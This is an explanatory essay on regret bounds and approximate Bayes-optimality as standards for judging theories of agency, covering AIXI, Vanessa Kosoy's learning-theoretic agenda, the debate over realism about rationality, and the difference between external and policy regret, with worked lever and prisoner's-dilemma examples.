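# Regret bounds and approximate Bayes-optimality as tests of a theory of agency

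## Agents, environments and the two standards

A formal theory of agency is a mathematical account of what it takes to pursue goals effectively in an environment the agent does not fully know. Most of its vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward. Several such theories exist, and no experiment shows which is best. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats AIXI, an agent introduced by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000, as the strongest known theoretical upper bound on machine intelligence. It also lists alternatives, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines (programs that rewrite themselves once they can prove that the change helps) and a theory of bounded rationality that limits the information a decision-maker can process.

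We can't choose between two theories of ideal agency by comparing predictions with measurements, as a physicist would, because such a theory sets a standard, and an agent that falls short of the standard doesn't refute it. Axioms don't settle which theory is better either, since rival theories tend to start from axioms that all sound sensible.

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), proposes to judge a theory of agency by what can be proved about the agents it describes. Her programme, set out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), takes two standards from the mathematics of learning. The first is that the agent loses little compared with one that knew its environment from the start. The second is that an agent with realistic computing power can come close to the best performance its beliefs allow. Proving that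 an agent meets either standard requires exact definitions.

### Policies, environments and beliefs

At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) defines both agent and environment as functions of the history, which is everything the agent has done and observed so far. A policy takes the history and gives the probability of each next action. An environment takes the history and the latest action, and gives the probability of each next observation and reward. This definition allows a very wide range of environments, including ones that depend on what the agent did a thousand steps ago and ones that change permanently.

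The agent's utility is the sum of its rewards, and one has to decide how far ahead to count. With a horizon T the sum stops after T steps:

U = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

With a discount γ, a number below 1, the sum runs on for ever but each later step counts for less:

U = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

At γ = 0.99 the weights add up to 100, so the agent plans roughly as if it had a hundred steps. But a reward a hundred steps away still counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. Genewein and colleagues point out that no discount is uniquely correct, so whoever states the problem has to choose one.

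A small example illustrates most of the definitions. An agent faces two levers, left and right, and has T pulls. One lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but the agent does not know which is which. Its hypothesis class, the set of environments it considers possible, contains L, in which the left lever gives the reward of 1, and R, in which the right lever does. Its prior is the probability it assigns to each hypothesis before observing anything, say p for L and 1 − p for R.

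Observations then change these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The new weight of a hypothesis μ after a history h is

w(μ | h) = w(μ) · μ(h) / Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(h)

where μ(h) is the probability that μ gives to what the agent observed, in view of the actions it took. A hypothesis gains weight if it made the observations likelier than its rivals did. With these levers a single pull settles everything, because a payment from the left lever has probability 1 under L and 0 under R. Noise slows this down. If the better lever paid with probability 0.6 and the worse with probability 0.4, one payment from the left lever would move an agent with even odds only from 0.5 to 0.6.

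Slivkins (2019) proves in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, a textbook on lever-pulling problems of this kind, that the updated beliefs depend only on the history, not on the algorithm that collected it. Two agents with the same prior and history therefore hold the same beliefs and can differ only in what they do next. This means a policy can be judged separately from the beliefs behind it.

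Most proved results concern a narrower kind of environment, the Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, the agent observes the state of the environment, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Each lever environment is an MDP with a single state, because no pull changes how the levers give rewards.

### Regret and regret bounds

Total reward is a poor measure of an agent's ability because, as Slivkins observes, some problems allow higher rewards than others. An agent that chooses perfectly between two low-reward levers can earn less than one that chooses badly between two high-reward levers. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), makes the same point about prediction. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still guesses wrong half the time, so an error count means little until one subtracts the errors of a predictor who knows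 the true probabilities.

Regret applies that subtraction to action. Write V_T(π, μ) for the expected utility of policy π over T steps in environment μ. The regret of π in μ is the expected utility of the best policy for that environment minus the expected utility that π gets there:

Reg_T(π, μ) = max_π′ V_T(π′, μ) − V_T(π, μ)

For the levers, the best policy for the true environment pulls the rewarding lever every time and earns T. Suppose an agent tries the left lever once, stays with it if it gives a reward, and otherwise switches for good. Its regret is 0 in L and 1 in R, where it wastes one pull and earns T − 1. Its regret therefore doesn't grow with the length of the game, and its regret per step is at most 1/T. With discounting, if utility is rescaled so that perfect play is worth 1, the wasted pull lowers the agent's utility by 1 − γ, which approaches 0 as γ approaches 1.

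A regret bound is a proved upper limit on regret for every environment in a class H:

Reg_T(π, μ) ≤ f(T) for every μ in H

In the example, f(T) = 1. A bound is sublinear if f(T)/T goes to zero as T grows, which means that the agent's average performance approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. The bound must hold in every environment. An agent that always pulls the left lever has no regret in L, but in R its regret is T, the worst possible. A regret bound limits worst-case regret, the maximum over all instances of a problem, which *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2022) distinguishes from regret in a single instance.

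Leike and colleagues call a class of problems learnable if a single algorithm has a sublinear regret guarantee for the whole class. If the algorithm could differ between environments, the requirement would be trivial, because each environment has a policy that is perfect for it (in L, pull left). The pair of levers is learnable because an algorithm can try one lever and then keep pulling the better one.

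Noisy levers make the proof more interesting. One payment no longer identifies the better lever, so the agent has to try each of them N times before it settles on the one with the higher average. Slivkins calls this algorithm Explore-First and bounds its regret by adding up two costs. Trying out the levers costs at most N, for the pulls spent on the worse one. After N tries, each average lies within about √(log T / N) of the lever's true value, except in cases so improbable that their contribution is negligible. If the agent nevertheless settles on the worse lever, the two must be nearly as good as each other, and each remaining pull loses at most an amount of that order. The total is of the order

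N + T · √(log T / N)

More exploration raises the left-hand term and lowers the right-hand one. The two balance when N is about T^(2/3) · (log T)^(1/3), and the regret is then of the same order. This is still sublinear, but making the game a thousand times longer cuts the regret per step only about tenfold (ignoring the logarithm), compared with a thousandfold for the noiseless levers. A tighter analysis would not improve the T^(2/3) rate, because no agent that fixes its exploration in advance and ignores what it sees afterwards can beat that rate in the worst case.

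Regret bounds are different from minimax regret, which is a rule for making a decision. Under this rule, a person works out the largest regret each option could lead to and takes the option for which it is smallest. Suppose she can pull one lever once or walk away with a sure 0.4. Either lever could leave her 1 short of the best choice, while walking away leaves her 0.6 short whichever lever pays. If she can't choose at random, she should walk away under the rule, even though pulling a lever has an expected value of 0.5 when each is equally likely to pay. Someone can think this is bad advice and still accept regret bounds. A regret bound is a theorem about how an agent performs over a whole course of play, however it makes its choices, and it can apply to an agent that never calculates a regret, such as the one that tries one lever and keeps the better.

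The emotion of regret is even further from the formal measure. Slivkins says the name refers to how much the algorithm "regrets" not knowing the best lever, but a gambler who makes the best available bet and loses may feel awful despite having zero formal regret. A gambler who never tries the better lever can feel content while accumulating formal regret.

### Bayes-optimality

Regret compares the agent with someone who knew more. Bayes-optimality asks only that it do as well as anyone could with the same beliefs. A policy is Bayes-optimal under a prior w if no policy has a higher expected utility when one averages over the hypotheses with the prior as weights:

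π_w = argmax_π Σ_μ w(μ) · V_T(π, μ)

One can find such a policy by treating what the agent knows as part of the state. *Value Directed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits with Structured Priors* (2017) describes how lever problems with a prior become MDPs in this way. The two noiseless levers need only three states, in which the agent doesn't know which lever pays, knows that left pays, or knows that right pays. If the agent pulls the left lever first, then with probability p it learns that left pays and earns T in total, and with probability 1 − p it learns that right pays and earns T − 1, so its expected total is T − (1 − p). Starting with the right lever gives T − p. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore starts with the lever it thinks is more likely to pay, and at even odds it may start with either.

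An agent is approximately Bayes-optimal if its expected utility falls short of the maximum by no more than a stated amount. The weaker notion is needed because exact Bayes-optimality usually takes far more computation than any real agent has.

Averages of regret over the prior are useful too. Bayesian regret is

BR_T(π) = Σ_μ w(μ) · Reg_T(π, μ)

When p = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent starts on the left and has regret 0 in L and 1 in R, so its Bayesian regret is 0.1. An agent that tosses a fair coin for its first pull and plays sensibly afterwards has an expected regret of 0.5 in both environments. The Bayes-optimal agent is therefore better on average (0.1 against 0.5), but the coin-tosser is better in the worst case (0.5 against 1).

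The gap can be much wider than half a pull. If p is 0.99 and T is 1,000, the agent that always pulls the left lever has an expected utility of 990 under the prior, against 999.99 for the Bayes-optimal agent. It is therefore approximately Bayes-optimal, to within 1 per cent of the total, although it learns nothing and gets no utility in R. *Value Directed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits with Structured Priors* concedes that a small bound on Bayesian regret is a somewhat weaker guarantee than one on ordinary regret, but defends it as a reasonable measure in most circumstances. Whether that defence is good enough depends on how far one trusts the prior. If R really does come up only once in a hundred games, an agent that always pulls left loses little on average.

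### AIXI

AIXI is a Bayes-optimal policy for an enormous hypothesis class and a prior that formalizes Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. The class contains every computable environment, meaning every one that a computer program could simulate. Each environment μ gets a prior weight of 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, so each extra bit halves the weight. Several policies may be Bayes-optimal under this prior, and *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that the definition does not specify which one is AIXI. If the class contained only the two lever environments, and the shortest program for L were one bit shorter than the one for R, AIXI would give L a probability of two thirds and start on the left. With the full class, no program can compute AIXI's choices exactly. Some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with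 more computing time, but Genewein and colleagues judge them still impractical.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* starts from AIXI, a simplistic model of an ideal agent whose defects are the problems a better theory should solve. By definition, no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, but this does not guarantee that AIXI does well in any particular environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that researchers once conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment. This is false in general, because AIXI may never do so if its universal prior is badly chosen.

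Solomonoff induction, the forecasting method inside AIXI, uses the same sort of prior but only has to guess the next symbol in a sequence. For any sequence of bits that a program of n bits can generate, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a limit of about 1.4n on the total number of wrong guesses, however long the sequence runs. That is a regret bound, since a predictor that knew the program would make no errors. AIXI has no such bound for its actions over the class of all computable environments, because in some of those environments the agent can make mistakes it cannot undo. Hutter wrote in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) that AIXI may count as Bayes-optimal by construction, and that the major problem was to find "a sufficiently strong but still satisfiable optimality notion".

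## Why a theory that supports such proofs is preferred

Kosoy's most concise explanation of her preference for theories with provable guarantees came in 2022, in a discussion of *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*. The essay argues that genes cannot directly attach fear or value to things the brain only learns to recognize during life, such as death. Kosoy had a theory in which agents can have goals about things they do not sense, and another participant asked what evidence she had for it. She answered that agency has a simple mathematical theory, as probability and computational complexity do. She judges her best guess at that theory by its simplicity, by whether it meets requirements that seem natural, and by whether one can prove non-trivial theorems with it. She added that her account of goals fitted in well because it still allowed one to talk about learnability,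 regret bounds and approximate Bayes-optimality. She also invited anyone who thought another theory equally good to name it, and said she would try to explain why it was worse.

### Judging a theory by what it yields

Mathematicians can prove theorems about chess, or about geometries that describe no real space, so it isn't obvious why theorems should count as evidence about agency. Kosoy's answer depends on a view of philosophy that she set out in 2018, when she first described her programme, and mostly stood by in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*.

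A scientist prefers simple theories that fit the data. Where no data can settle a question, Kosoy prefers simple theories that fit our intuitions, but only about cases where intuition seems reliable because they are simple, familiar or much discussed. For example, if an agent knows that the right lever pays and the left one doesn't, everyone agrees it should pull the right one, and recommending the left would count against a theory. One then applies the theory to new cases and checks whether its answers come to seem right after enough thought.

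She expects progress to come by successive approximation. Researchers start with a grossly simplified model that captures some important part of the problem, solve it, and then attack its assumptions to get a better model. They stop when the model has no obvious faults and they can't improve it despite their best efforts. Moving from noiseless to noisy levers is a small example, since it adds the problem of how long to explore.

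Theorems matter in this method because they reveal consequences that nobody deliberately put into the model. For example, a definition of a good agent can seem attractive even though no agent satisfies it. A proof of this shows that researchers must change either the definition or the class of environments.

Kosoy defends expected utility in the same way. The usual defence is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that people whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions (for instance, if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C) choose as if they were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Critics often attack the conditions one at a time. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy replies that they miss the point, because the theorem is a piece of evidence and nobody should expect a watertight proof that expected utility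 is philosophically correct. She gives more weight to the fields that researchers have built on expected utility, including control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning theory. When a theory follows from plausible assumptions, she takes its richness, its connections with other knowledge, its explanatory power and its practical usefulness each as a sign that it is on the right track.

This is a reasonable argument, but convenience could produce some of the same signs. Expected utility is easy to calculate with because a planner can evaluate each possible continuation separately and then average the values. A decision rule without this property might be a better account of rational choice and still have fewer theorems, only because it is harder to work with.

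Kosoy points out that useful departures from expected utility have come from work on concrete problems and can be translated back into its terms. In quantilization, an agent picks at random from the best fraction of its options instead of taking the single best one. In Nash bargaining, one maximizes the product of several parties' expected utilities. She regards both as special cases of infra-Bayesianism, her own theory of agents whose hypotheses leave part of the environment unspecified, and she can rewrite infra-Bayesianism as expected utility maximization in a game against an adversary. These translations show that the mathematics of expected utility remains useful. They are weaker evidence that expected utility is correct, because a framework flexible enough to redescribe its rivals could do so even if one of them were right.

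### Why the guarantee should hold in each environment

Many kinds of theorem could make a theory fruitful. Kosoy particularly wants frequentist guarantees, which hold in each environment of a class as well as on average.

As part of her case, she proposes that an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. Learning which of several hypotheses is true then means converging on the best behaviour for the true one, whichever it is. A sublinear regret bound proves that the agent does this, and also limits how long the learning takes.

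The time can vary enormously between problems that look alike. In the noisy-lever example, the levers pay with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Each payment from the left lever multiplies the odds that it is the better one by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. An agent that starts with even odds becomes 99 per cent sure once it has seen 12 more payments than failures, which takes about 60 pulls on average if the left lever really is better. If the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, it would take nearly 6,000. Kosoy wants such figures because anyone who plans to have an AI system learn human values needs to know whether the system will get enough information to do so in a reasonable time.

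Kosoy's definition of learning is narrower than the ordinary one. Suppose the machine with the levers contains a lamp that is either red or green and has no effect on the payments. An agent that plays the levers perfectly behaves optimally whatever the lamp's colour, so by her definition it has learned the colour, although it has never seen the lamp. One could instead say that an agent has learned a fact when its beliefs converge on it, which would not require any guarantee about its actions. Kosoy's definition seems defensible for a theory of pursuing goals, because the lamp's colour makes no difference to the agent's success, but someone who thinks of learning in terms of beliefs will not feel compelled to accept it. The point about speed is harder to reject, since a theory of agency that doesn't specify how much evidence an agent needs is missing something important on either definition.

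Kosoy also argues that a Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over many possible universes, but we observe only one. Without a further guarantee, she sees no clear reason why such an agent would do especially well in our universe, or why an agent that does well here should be Bayes-optimal.

A Bayesian can answer that a prior expresses how confident the agent is about the only universe there is, not how common each kind of universe is in a population. An agent that is 99 per cent sure of the left lever is making what it considers the best bet, not sacrificing its interests in this universe for 99 others. This answer is good when the probabilities rest on evidence, such as a casino's records of which lever usually pays. It is less good for a prior like AIXI's, whose weights come from the lengths of programs, because those lengths depend on the programming language and no records show that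 one language gives better odds than another. A guarantee for each environment is valuable here because it holds whatever the odds are.

A regret bound still depends on which environments are in the class, and Kosoy concedes in the same passage that our universe isn't one of them. An agent with limited computing power can only use hypotheses that are simple enough for it to work with, and the universe that contains the agent is more complicated than that. An ordinary regret bound therefore doesn't cover our universe either. Her argument supports a stronger guarantee, which would hold even when every hypothesis is false, and an ordinary regret bound is at most a step towards it.

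Another of Kosoy's reasons is specific to AI alignment. If the utility function in the theorem represents what people want, low regret means that they lose little, so the regret bound is to some extent a guarantee of alignment. The guarantee would be trivial if somebody gave the agent the correct utility function, but Kosoy has studied set-ups in which the agent has no direct access to the true reward and learns from a human adviser. In these set-ups, a theorem can still limit the agent's losses as measured by the true reward.

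The qualification "to some extent" matters, because small errors in the utility function add up. Suppose the function in the theorem is wrong by at most ε at each step, so that it misjudges any policy by at most εT over T steps. It may undervalue the truly best policy by that much and overvalue the agent's own policy by the same amount. The most one can then prove about regret by the true standard is

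Reg_T ≤ f(T) + 2εT

With ε = 0.05 and T = 1,000, the extra term is 100, or a tenth of the largest possible total, and learning more about the environment doesn't reduce it. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy claims only that proofs of alignment reduce the problem to becoming confident in the model's assumptions. She compares them to a provably secure protocol, which doesn't protect a person who uses her birthday as a password.

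Kosoy's remaining reason is empirical. Evolution selected humans for success in an environment where they gathered berries and ran from lions, yet they can also write code and design rockets. She takes this as a hint that some frequentist guarantee underlies intelligence.

Human success in new environments is evidence that a simple algorithm exists which solves a very wide range of problems, because that success is much more likely if one does. Selection has a fair chance of finding such an algorithm, since trial and error finds simple things more easily than complicated ones. If intelligence were instead a large collection of unrelated tricks, each fitted to one kind of problem, selection on the problems of the savannah should have produced almost nothing that helps with rockets.

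A plausible position in between is that intelligence consists of many innovations, each of which helps somewhat with a fairly broad range of tasks. The human body seems to be like this. Hands turned out to be good for playing the piano, but nobody concludes from this that a simple theory of manipulation explains why. Kosoy replies that the body does have a simple core, more or less a spine and jointed limbs with fingers on the hands, and that most other details only make it more efficient. She thinks few of the innovations behind intelligence would matter if one measured performance only roughly.

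Even if she is right, we can't tell from the evidence how wide a range of environments the guarantee covers. All the environments in which humans have succeeded obey the same physics, and humans built many of them to suit themselves. A regret bound has to hold in every environment of its class, including those nobody would build. Humans might also do well in so many places because they were born with expectations that suit this world.

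### Whether a good prior is enough

A critic put this alternative to Kosoy in 2018. The critic argued that evolution tries out many priors, including many simple ones, so it could well produce an animal that runs something like AIXI with a simple prior that happens to suit our world. Such an animal would do well here without any guarantee about environments in general. The critic therefore proposed giving the agent a fixed prior and letting it maximize expected utility, and thought it was wrong to ask for guarantees over a broad class of environments in a world where some mistakes are irreversible.

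Kosoy objected that agents with simple priors often do badly in particular worlds because of what she calls "Bayesian paranoia". An agent might find it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell. It then never lifts the arm, so it never learns that nothing would have happened.

Suppose, for example, that the agent earns 0.99 per step with its arm down. In the ordinary world it earns 1 per step with its arm up, but in the hell world raising the arm once leaves it with 0 for ever. If the agent gives the hell world a probability of 0.02, raising the arm has an expected value of 0.98 per step, so the Bayes-optimal choice is to keep the arm down. The agent observes the same things in both worlds while its arm is down, so it never learns which world it is in and keeps its arm down at every later step. In the ordinary world, its regret after T steps is therefore 0.01T, which grows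 in proportion to time even though the agent is Bayes-optimal.

Kosoy suspects that our intuitive idea of rationality includes some optimism. When scientists began to experiment with electricity and chemical reactions, they arguably didn't know enough physics to be sure they wouldn't destroy the world, but they had few other ways to make progress.

The example shows that Bayes-optimality isn't enough for learning, but not that requiring a regret bound solves the problem, because no agent has a sublinear regret bound in both worlds. An agent that keeps its arm down loses 0.01 per step in the ordinary world, and one that raises it early loses almost everything in the hell world. A bound therefore requires leaving one of the worlds out of the hypothesis class, which is a judgement about what the world is like, much like the critic's choice of a prior. We can use Kosoy's test to check whether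 a given judgement leaves the agent able to learn, but not whether the judgement is correct.

The critic still held that evolution explains why an evolved agent has a good prior, but came to accept that we also need to explain why any simple prior does well in our universe. Bayesian theory doesn't prove that such a prior exists. If physics is simple, an agent with unlimited computing power could be born knowing it, but the critic knew of no similar argument for agents with limited computing power. Kosoy agreed that evolution should give us a prior that is simple and assigns a high probability to the true environment. She added that the prior must also be approximately learnable, or the high probability won't lead to good performance.

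Her second argument was that, as far as she knew, computationally feasible agents could come close to Bayes-optimality for certain learnable classes but not in general, though she had no proof. In 2023 she reported in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that, once irreversible mistakes are possible, approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, even with a small number of deterministic hypotheses. (A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.) This weakens the proposal to rely on a good prior alone, since an agent can have excellent beliefs and no practical way to work out how to act on them. It doesn't refute the proposal, because the result concerns the hardest cases and a particular prior may avoid them.

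### Whether provable means true

If researchers prefer theories that allow proofs, they may end up with theories of whatever is easy to prove things about. Kosoy's own survey of the results, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, gives some reason to worry. She lists priors for which a feasible agent can come close to Bayes-optimality, such as those over Markov decision processes with a small number of states, but says that all of them have serious shortcomings. They exclude irreversible changes, usually contain no preference for simple hypotheses, and aren't rich enough to describe the real world. This last gap is very large, since a model of only 20 objects with 10 possible states each already has 10²⁰ states.

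Successive approximation is supposed to deal with this problem. One first proves a theorem about a toy world, then drops one of the assumptions that made it a toy. Kosoy's stated end goals include a prior that favours simple hypotheses, is rich enough for sophisticated models of the real world, and still permits a feasible algorithm with a good regret bound, setting aside irreversible mistakes. These requirements make it harder to pass the test by choosing an easy subject. But this defence works only if researchers can still prove similar theorems under weaker assumptions, which is a matter of track record. Someone judging a theory by its proofs should therefore check which assumptions each proof needed and whether anyone has since removed them.

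A related worry is that nothing outside the mathematics can correct the theory. Altair (2025) describes this difficulty in *Agent foundations*, an essay on the mathematical study of agents. In the usual picture, a scientific theory gains support by correctly predicting something nobody had yet observed, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms, neither of which has to correspond to anything real. The essay's title says that the field is not really science or mathematics. Critics reply that theories which began as pure reasoning became reliable only because people later checked them against experiments and threw many of them out.

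Defenders of the approach sometimes compare it to early astronomy. People who believed that the planets moved in perfect circles were wrong, but they were closer to the truth than anyone who thought planetary motion was too messy for mathematics. The comparison also helps the critics, because measurements of Mars led Johannes Kepler to replace circles with ellipses. Kosoy thinks that data alone are a poor guide to new kinds of AI system, but that theory and experiment together can be a very good one. Her preference for provable theories so far lacks an equivalent of the Mars measurements, a result that could force supporters to abandon a theory even if all its theorems were correct.

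### Whether rationality has a simple theory

Kosoy's method also assumes that there is a simple theory to find. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned this assumption in September 2018 and called it "realism about rationality". According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki article on the debate that followed, people also disagree about what the disagreement is.

Ngo explained the idea by comparing momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can describe momentum with precise equations and prove things about it. Fitness is indispensable in biology, but nobody can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its basic traits, because it depends on almost everything about the organism and its environment. Realists about rationality think intelligence is more like momentum, but Ngo thought it was probably more like fitness, partly because intelligence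 in humans, animals and neural networks all looks very messy. He didn't count AIXI as a counterexample, just as he wouldn't count physics as a simple description of biology.

Kosoy answered that even fitness has a good definition, as an organism's expected number of descendants, and that mathematical models of evolution are respectable. These models describe which kinds of evolution are possible and what they depend on, rather than any particular bird. Similarly, we can expect a fairly simple theory of how planets form continents, but not a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. Her theory is supposed to be about minds in general, and a human brain is like the coastline, one rather arbitrary example out of a huge number of possible minds.

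Ngo replied that an abstract theory of evolution doesn't help anyone build a better bird. An equally abstract theory of intelligence might imply that agents achieve less when other agents oppose them, which is true but of little use for safety. Kosoy thought cryptography was a better comparison. People used secret codes for thousands of years with almost no theory, and a sceptic in the 1930s could have said that the subject was too messy to have one. Designers now trace the security of many protocols back to a few mathematical conjectures. The example shows that a messy practical subject can have a useful theory, but it doesn't show that intelligence has one, and many practical subjects have never had a theory of this kind.

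Neither side of this exchange had much evidence from AI. Ngo accepted that the existing mathematical theory of learning counted in favour of realism, but said that as far as he knew it had not played an important part in the success of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Kosoy said it had played a part, though only a minor one, because some deep learning algorithms are adapted from ones with theoretical guarantees.

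Another objection is that algorithms tend to get more complicated as they get better. The method students learn for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. A cleverer method takes about n^2.8, and the methods that take about n^2.4 are far more complicated. If good algorithms for intelligence are like this, the best ones may be too complicated for anyone to prove much about. Kosoy replied that we could still have a simple theory of how well any algorithm can do, even if the algorithms themselves are messy. This reply is strong for regret bounds, because the proof that an agent which fixes its exploration in advance can't beat a regret of order T^(2/3) applies to every such agent, however complicated its program. But a proof about the limits on all algorithms doesn't establish whether a particular messy one comes close to them, which someone responsible for a real AI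 system would need to know.

In 2025, in the discussion of Altair's essay, Ngo wrote that his position had shifted dramatically over the previous few years and that he now held something very close to the realism he had once doubted. He also thought researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

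## Choosing what the agent is compared with

Regret is the difference between the agent's reward and that of whatever it is compared with, so it depends as much on the comparison as on the agent. The definition given earlier compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment. Other comparisons are common, and under some of them an agent can have zero regret while doing badly by any ordinary standard. Anyone who judges a theory by its regret bounds therefore has to check which comparison each bound uses.

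### What the comparison agent knows

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment. This is the most demanding choice, since no policy can get more reward in that environment. It also counts every effect of the agent's actions, including delayed ones. Its drawback is that the best policy is chosen using facts that nobody could have known.

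Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps to use a machine with a six-digit code. It can enter one code per step, and earns a reward of 1 each time it enters the right one and nothing otherwise. The best policy for the true environment enters the right code from the start and earns 1,000. An agent that doesn't know the code can try at most 1,000 of the million codes, and at best earns about 0.5 on average. Its regret is then about 999.5, which hardly distinguishes it from an agent that does nothing and has a regret of 1,000.

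Kosoy has also considered a comparison with an optimal agent that has all of a human user's knowledge but doesn't know the true environment. She calls the corresponding kind of learnability "subjective". Suppose the user remembers that the code is the end of one of her three old phone numbers, but not which. An optimal agent with this knowledge makes one wrong attempt on average and earns 999. An AI system that spends one step asking her and then tries the three endings earns 998 on average, so its regret is 1. A system that never asks still loses almost all of the reward. If the user had no idea of the code either, the comparison agent would earn only about 0.5, so an AI system that failed to find the code would have little regret.

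This is a sensible standard for an assistant because it penalizes the system for failing to learn what the user could have told it, not for failing to guess. But it inherits the user's mistakes. If she has misremembered all three numbers, the system can match the comparison agent and never find the code. The standard also needs a user, so it can't serve as a general test of agency.

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, a human adviser also supplies knowledge, which helps the agent achieve low regret, but Kosoy still measures regret against the best policy for the true environment.

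### The best fixed action in hindsight

Much of learning theory uses an easier comparison, between the agent's total payoff after n rounds and the most it would have earned by choosing the same action every time. This has the advantage that the agent needs no hypotheses about its environment. The payoffs don't have to follow fixed probabilities, as they did with the noisy levers, and an opponent may even choose them afresh in every round.

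An agent that doesn't randomize will fail against such an opponent. As Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, the opponent can predict the agent's choice, give it a payoff of 0 and give every other action 1. The agent then earns nothing, although some fixed action would have earned at least half the maximum. The exponential weights algorithm avoids this. It gives each action a weight that grows with the payoffs the action would have brought so far, and picks at random in proportion to the weights. If there are k actions with payoffs between 0 and 1, and the agent learns after each round what all of them would have paid, its expected regret per round is at most

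2 · √(ln k / n)

With two actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.017, whatever the opponent does.

But the best fixed action may be a poor one. Someone who decides each morning whether to take an umbrella achieves little by doing only as well as the better of "always" and "never". She could instead compare herself with every rule that tells her what to do for each possible forecast. With 20 possible forecasts, there are 2²⁰ such rules, or just over a million. Treating each rule as an action in the formula raises the limit only to about 0.07 per round.

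For this reason, a limited set of policies is often a good compromise. Researchers can make the standard harder by enlarging the set, without requiring the agent to have a correct hypothesis about where the payoffs come from. However, low regret only shows that the agent did nearly as well as the best policy in the set, which may itself perform poorly. The calculation also assumes that an action affects the payoff only in its own round, just as taking an umbrella one day doesn't change the next day's weather. Hartline describes the classical model as stateless because it makes this assumption.

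### When the surroundings respond

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that the usual measure loses much of its meaning once the other side reacts to the agent. Write u_t(a₁, …, a_t) for the reward in round t, which may now depend on all the agent's actions so far. The usual measure, external regret, is

R_T = max_a Σ_t u_t(a₁, …, a_(t−1), a) − Σ_t u_t(a₁, …, a_t)

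The left-hand sum replaces the action in each round but keeps the agent's real history before it. It therefore holds the other side's past moves fixed, as if the agent could secretly have played something else without anyone responding. Arora and colleagues point out that no agent could ever be in this situation. They define policy regret, in which the other side responds to the alternative:

P_T = max_a Σ_t u_t(a, …, a) − Σ_t u_t(a₁, …, a_t)

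The prisoner's dilemma shows how much the two can differ. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the agent plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move.

Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. If we hold tit-for-tat's moves fixed (one cooperation and 99 defections), always cooperating would have earned only 3, so the agent's external regret is zero. An agent that always cooperates earns 300, but tit-for-tat then cooperates every time, and always defecting against those same moves would have earned 500, so this agent's external regret is 200.

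The ranking reverses under policy regret. Tit-for-tat would have answered steady cooperation with cooperation, so the defector could have earned 300 instead of 104 and has a policy regret of 196. The cooperator has none, because always defecting would have earned only 104. Cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last earns 302, slightly more than either fixed action.

| | Always defect | Always cooperate |
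|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 104 | 300 |
| External regret | 0 | 200 |
| Policy regret | 196 | 0 |
| Regret against the best policy for tit-for-tat | 198 | 2 |

Other agents have the same problem. Whenever an agent cooperates, defecting in that round would have earned at least 1 more against the same move, so its external regret is at least the number of times it cooperates. An agent with sublinear external regret must defect in almost every round, and it earns little more than 1 per round when it could have earned 3. Arora and colleagues remark that an algorithm can lower its regret in this way by "learning how to make its competitors look bad".

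The agent also cannot satisfy both standards. To have sublinear policy regret against tit-for-tat, it must cooperate in almost every round, which gives it an external regret of nearly 2 per round. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) states a general theorem that in some environments, any sequence of actions that does well by one measure does badly by the other.

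They also found that the conflict disappears in games between two self-interested learners if both use algorithms that have low external regret and change their behaviour only gradually. Both players then have low policy regret too, because the policy regret in this theorem replaces the agent's actions over a limited number of recent rounds, and a slow learner barely reacts in that time. Low policy regret can still go with a bad outcome when the comparison allows only brief changes of behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such learners end up defecting almost always and get about 1 each per round. Neither has much regret, because a short spell of cooperation wouldn't have led the other to cooperate.

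An agent can learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat if it judges its actions over longer stretches. Arora and colleagues (2012) take an algorithm with low external regret, make it repeat each action for a batch of rounds, and then give it only the average reward for the batch. In batches of ten, defecting earns a total of 14 if the agent cooperated in the previous batch and 10 if it defected, while cooperating earns 30 and 27 respectively. The algorithm now learns to cooperate because cooperating earns more over each batch, even though defecting would earn more in each round if the opponent's move were held fixed.

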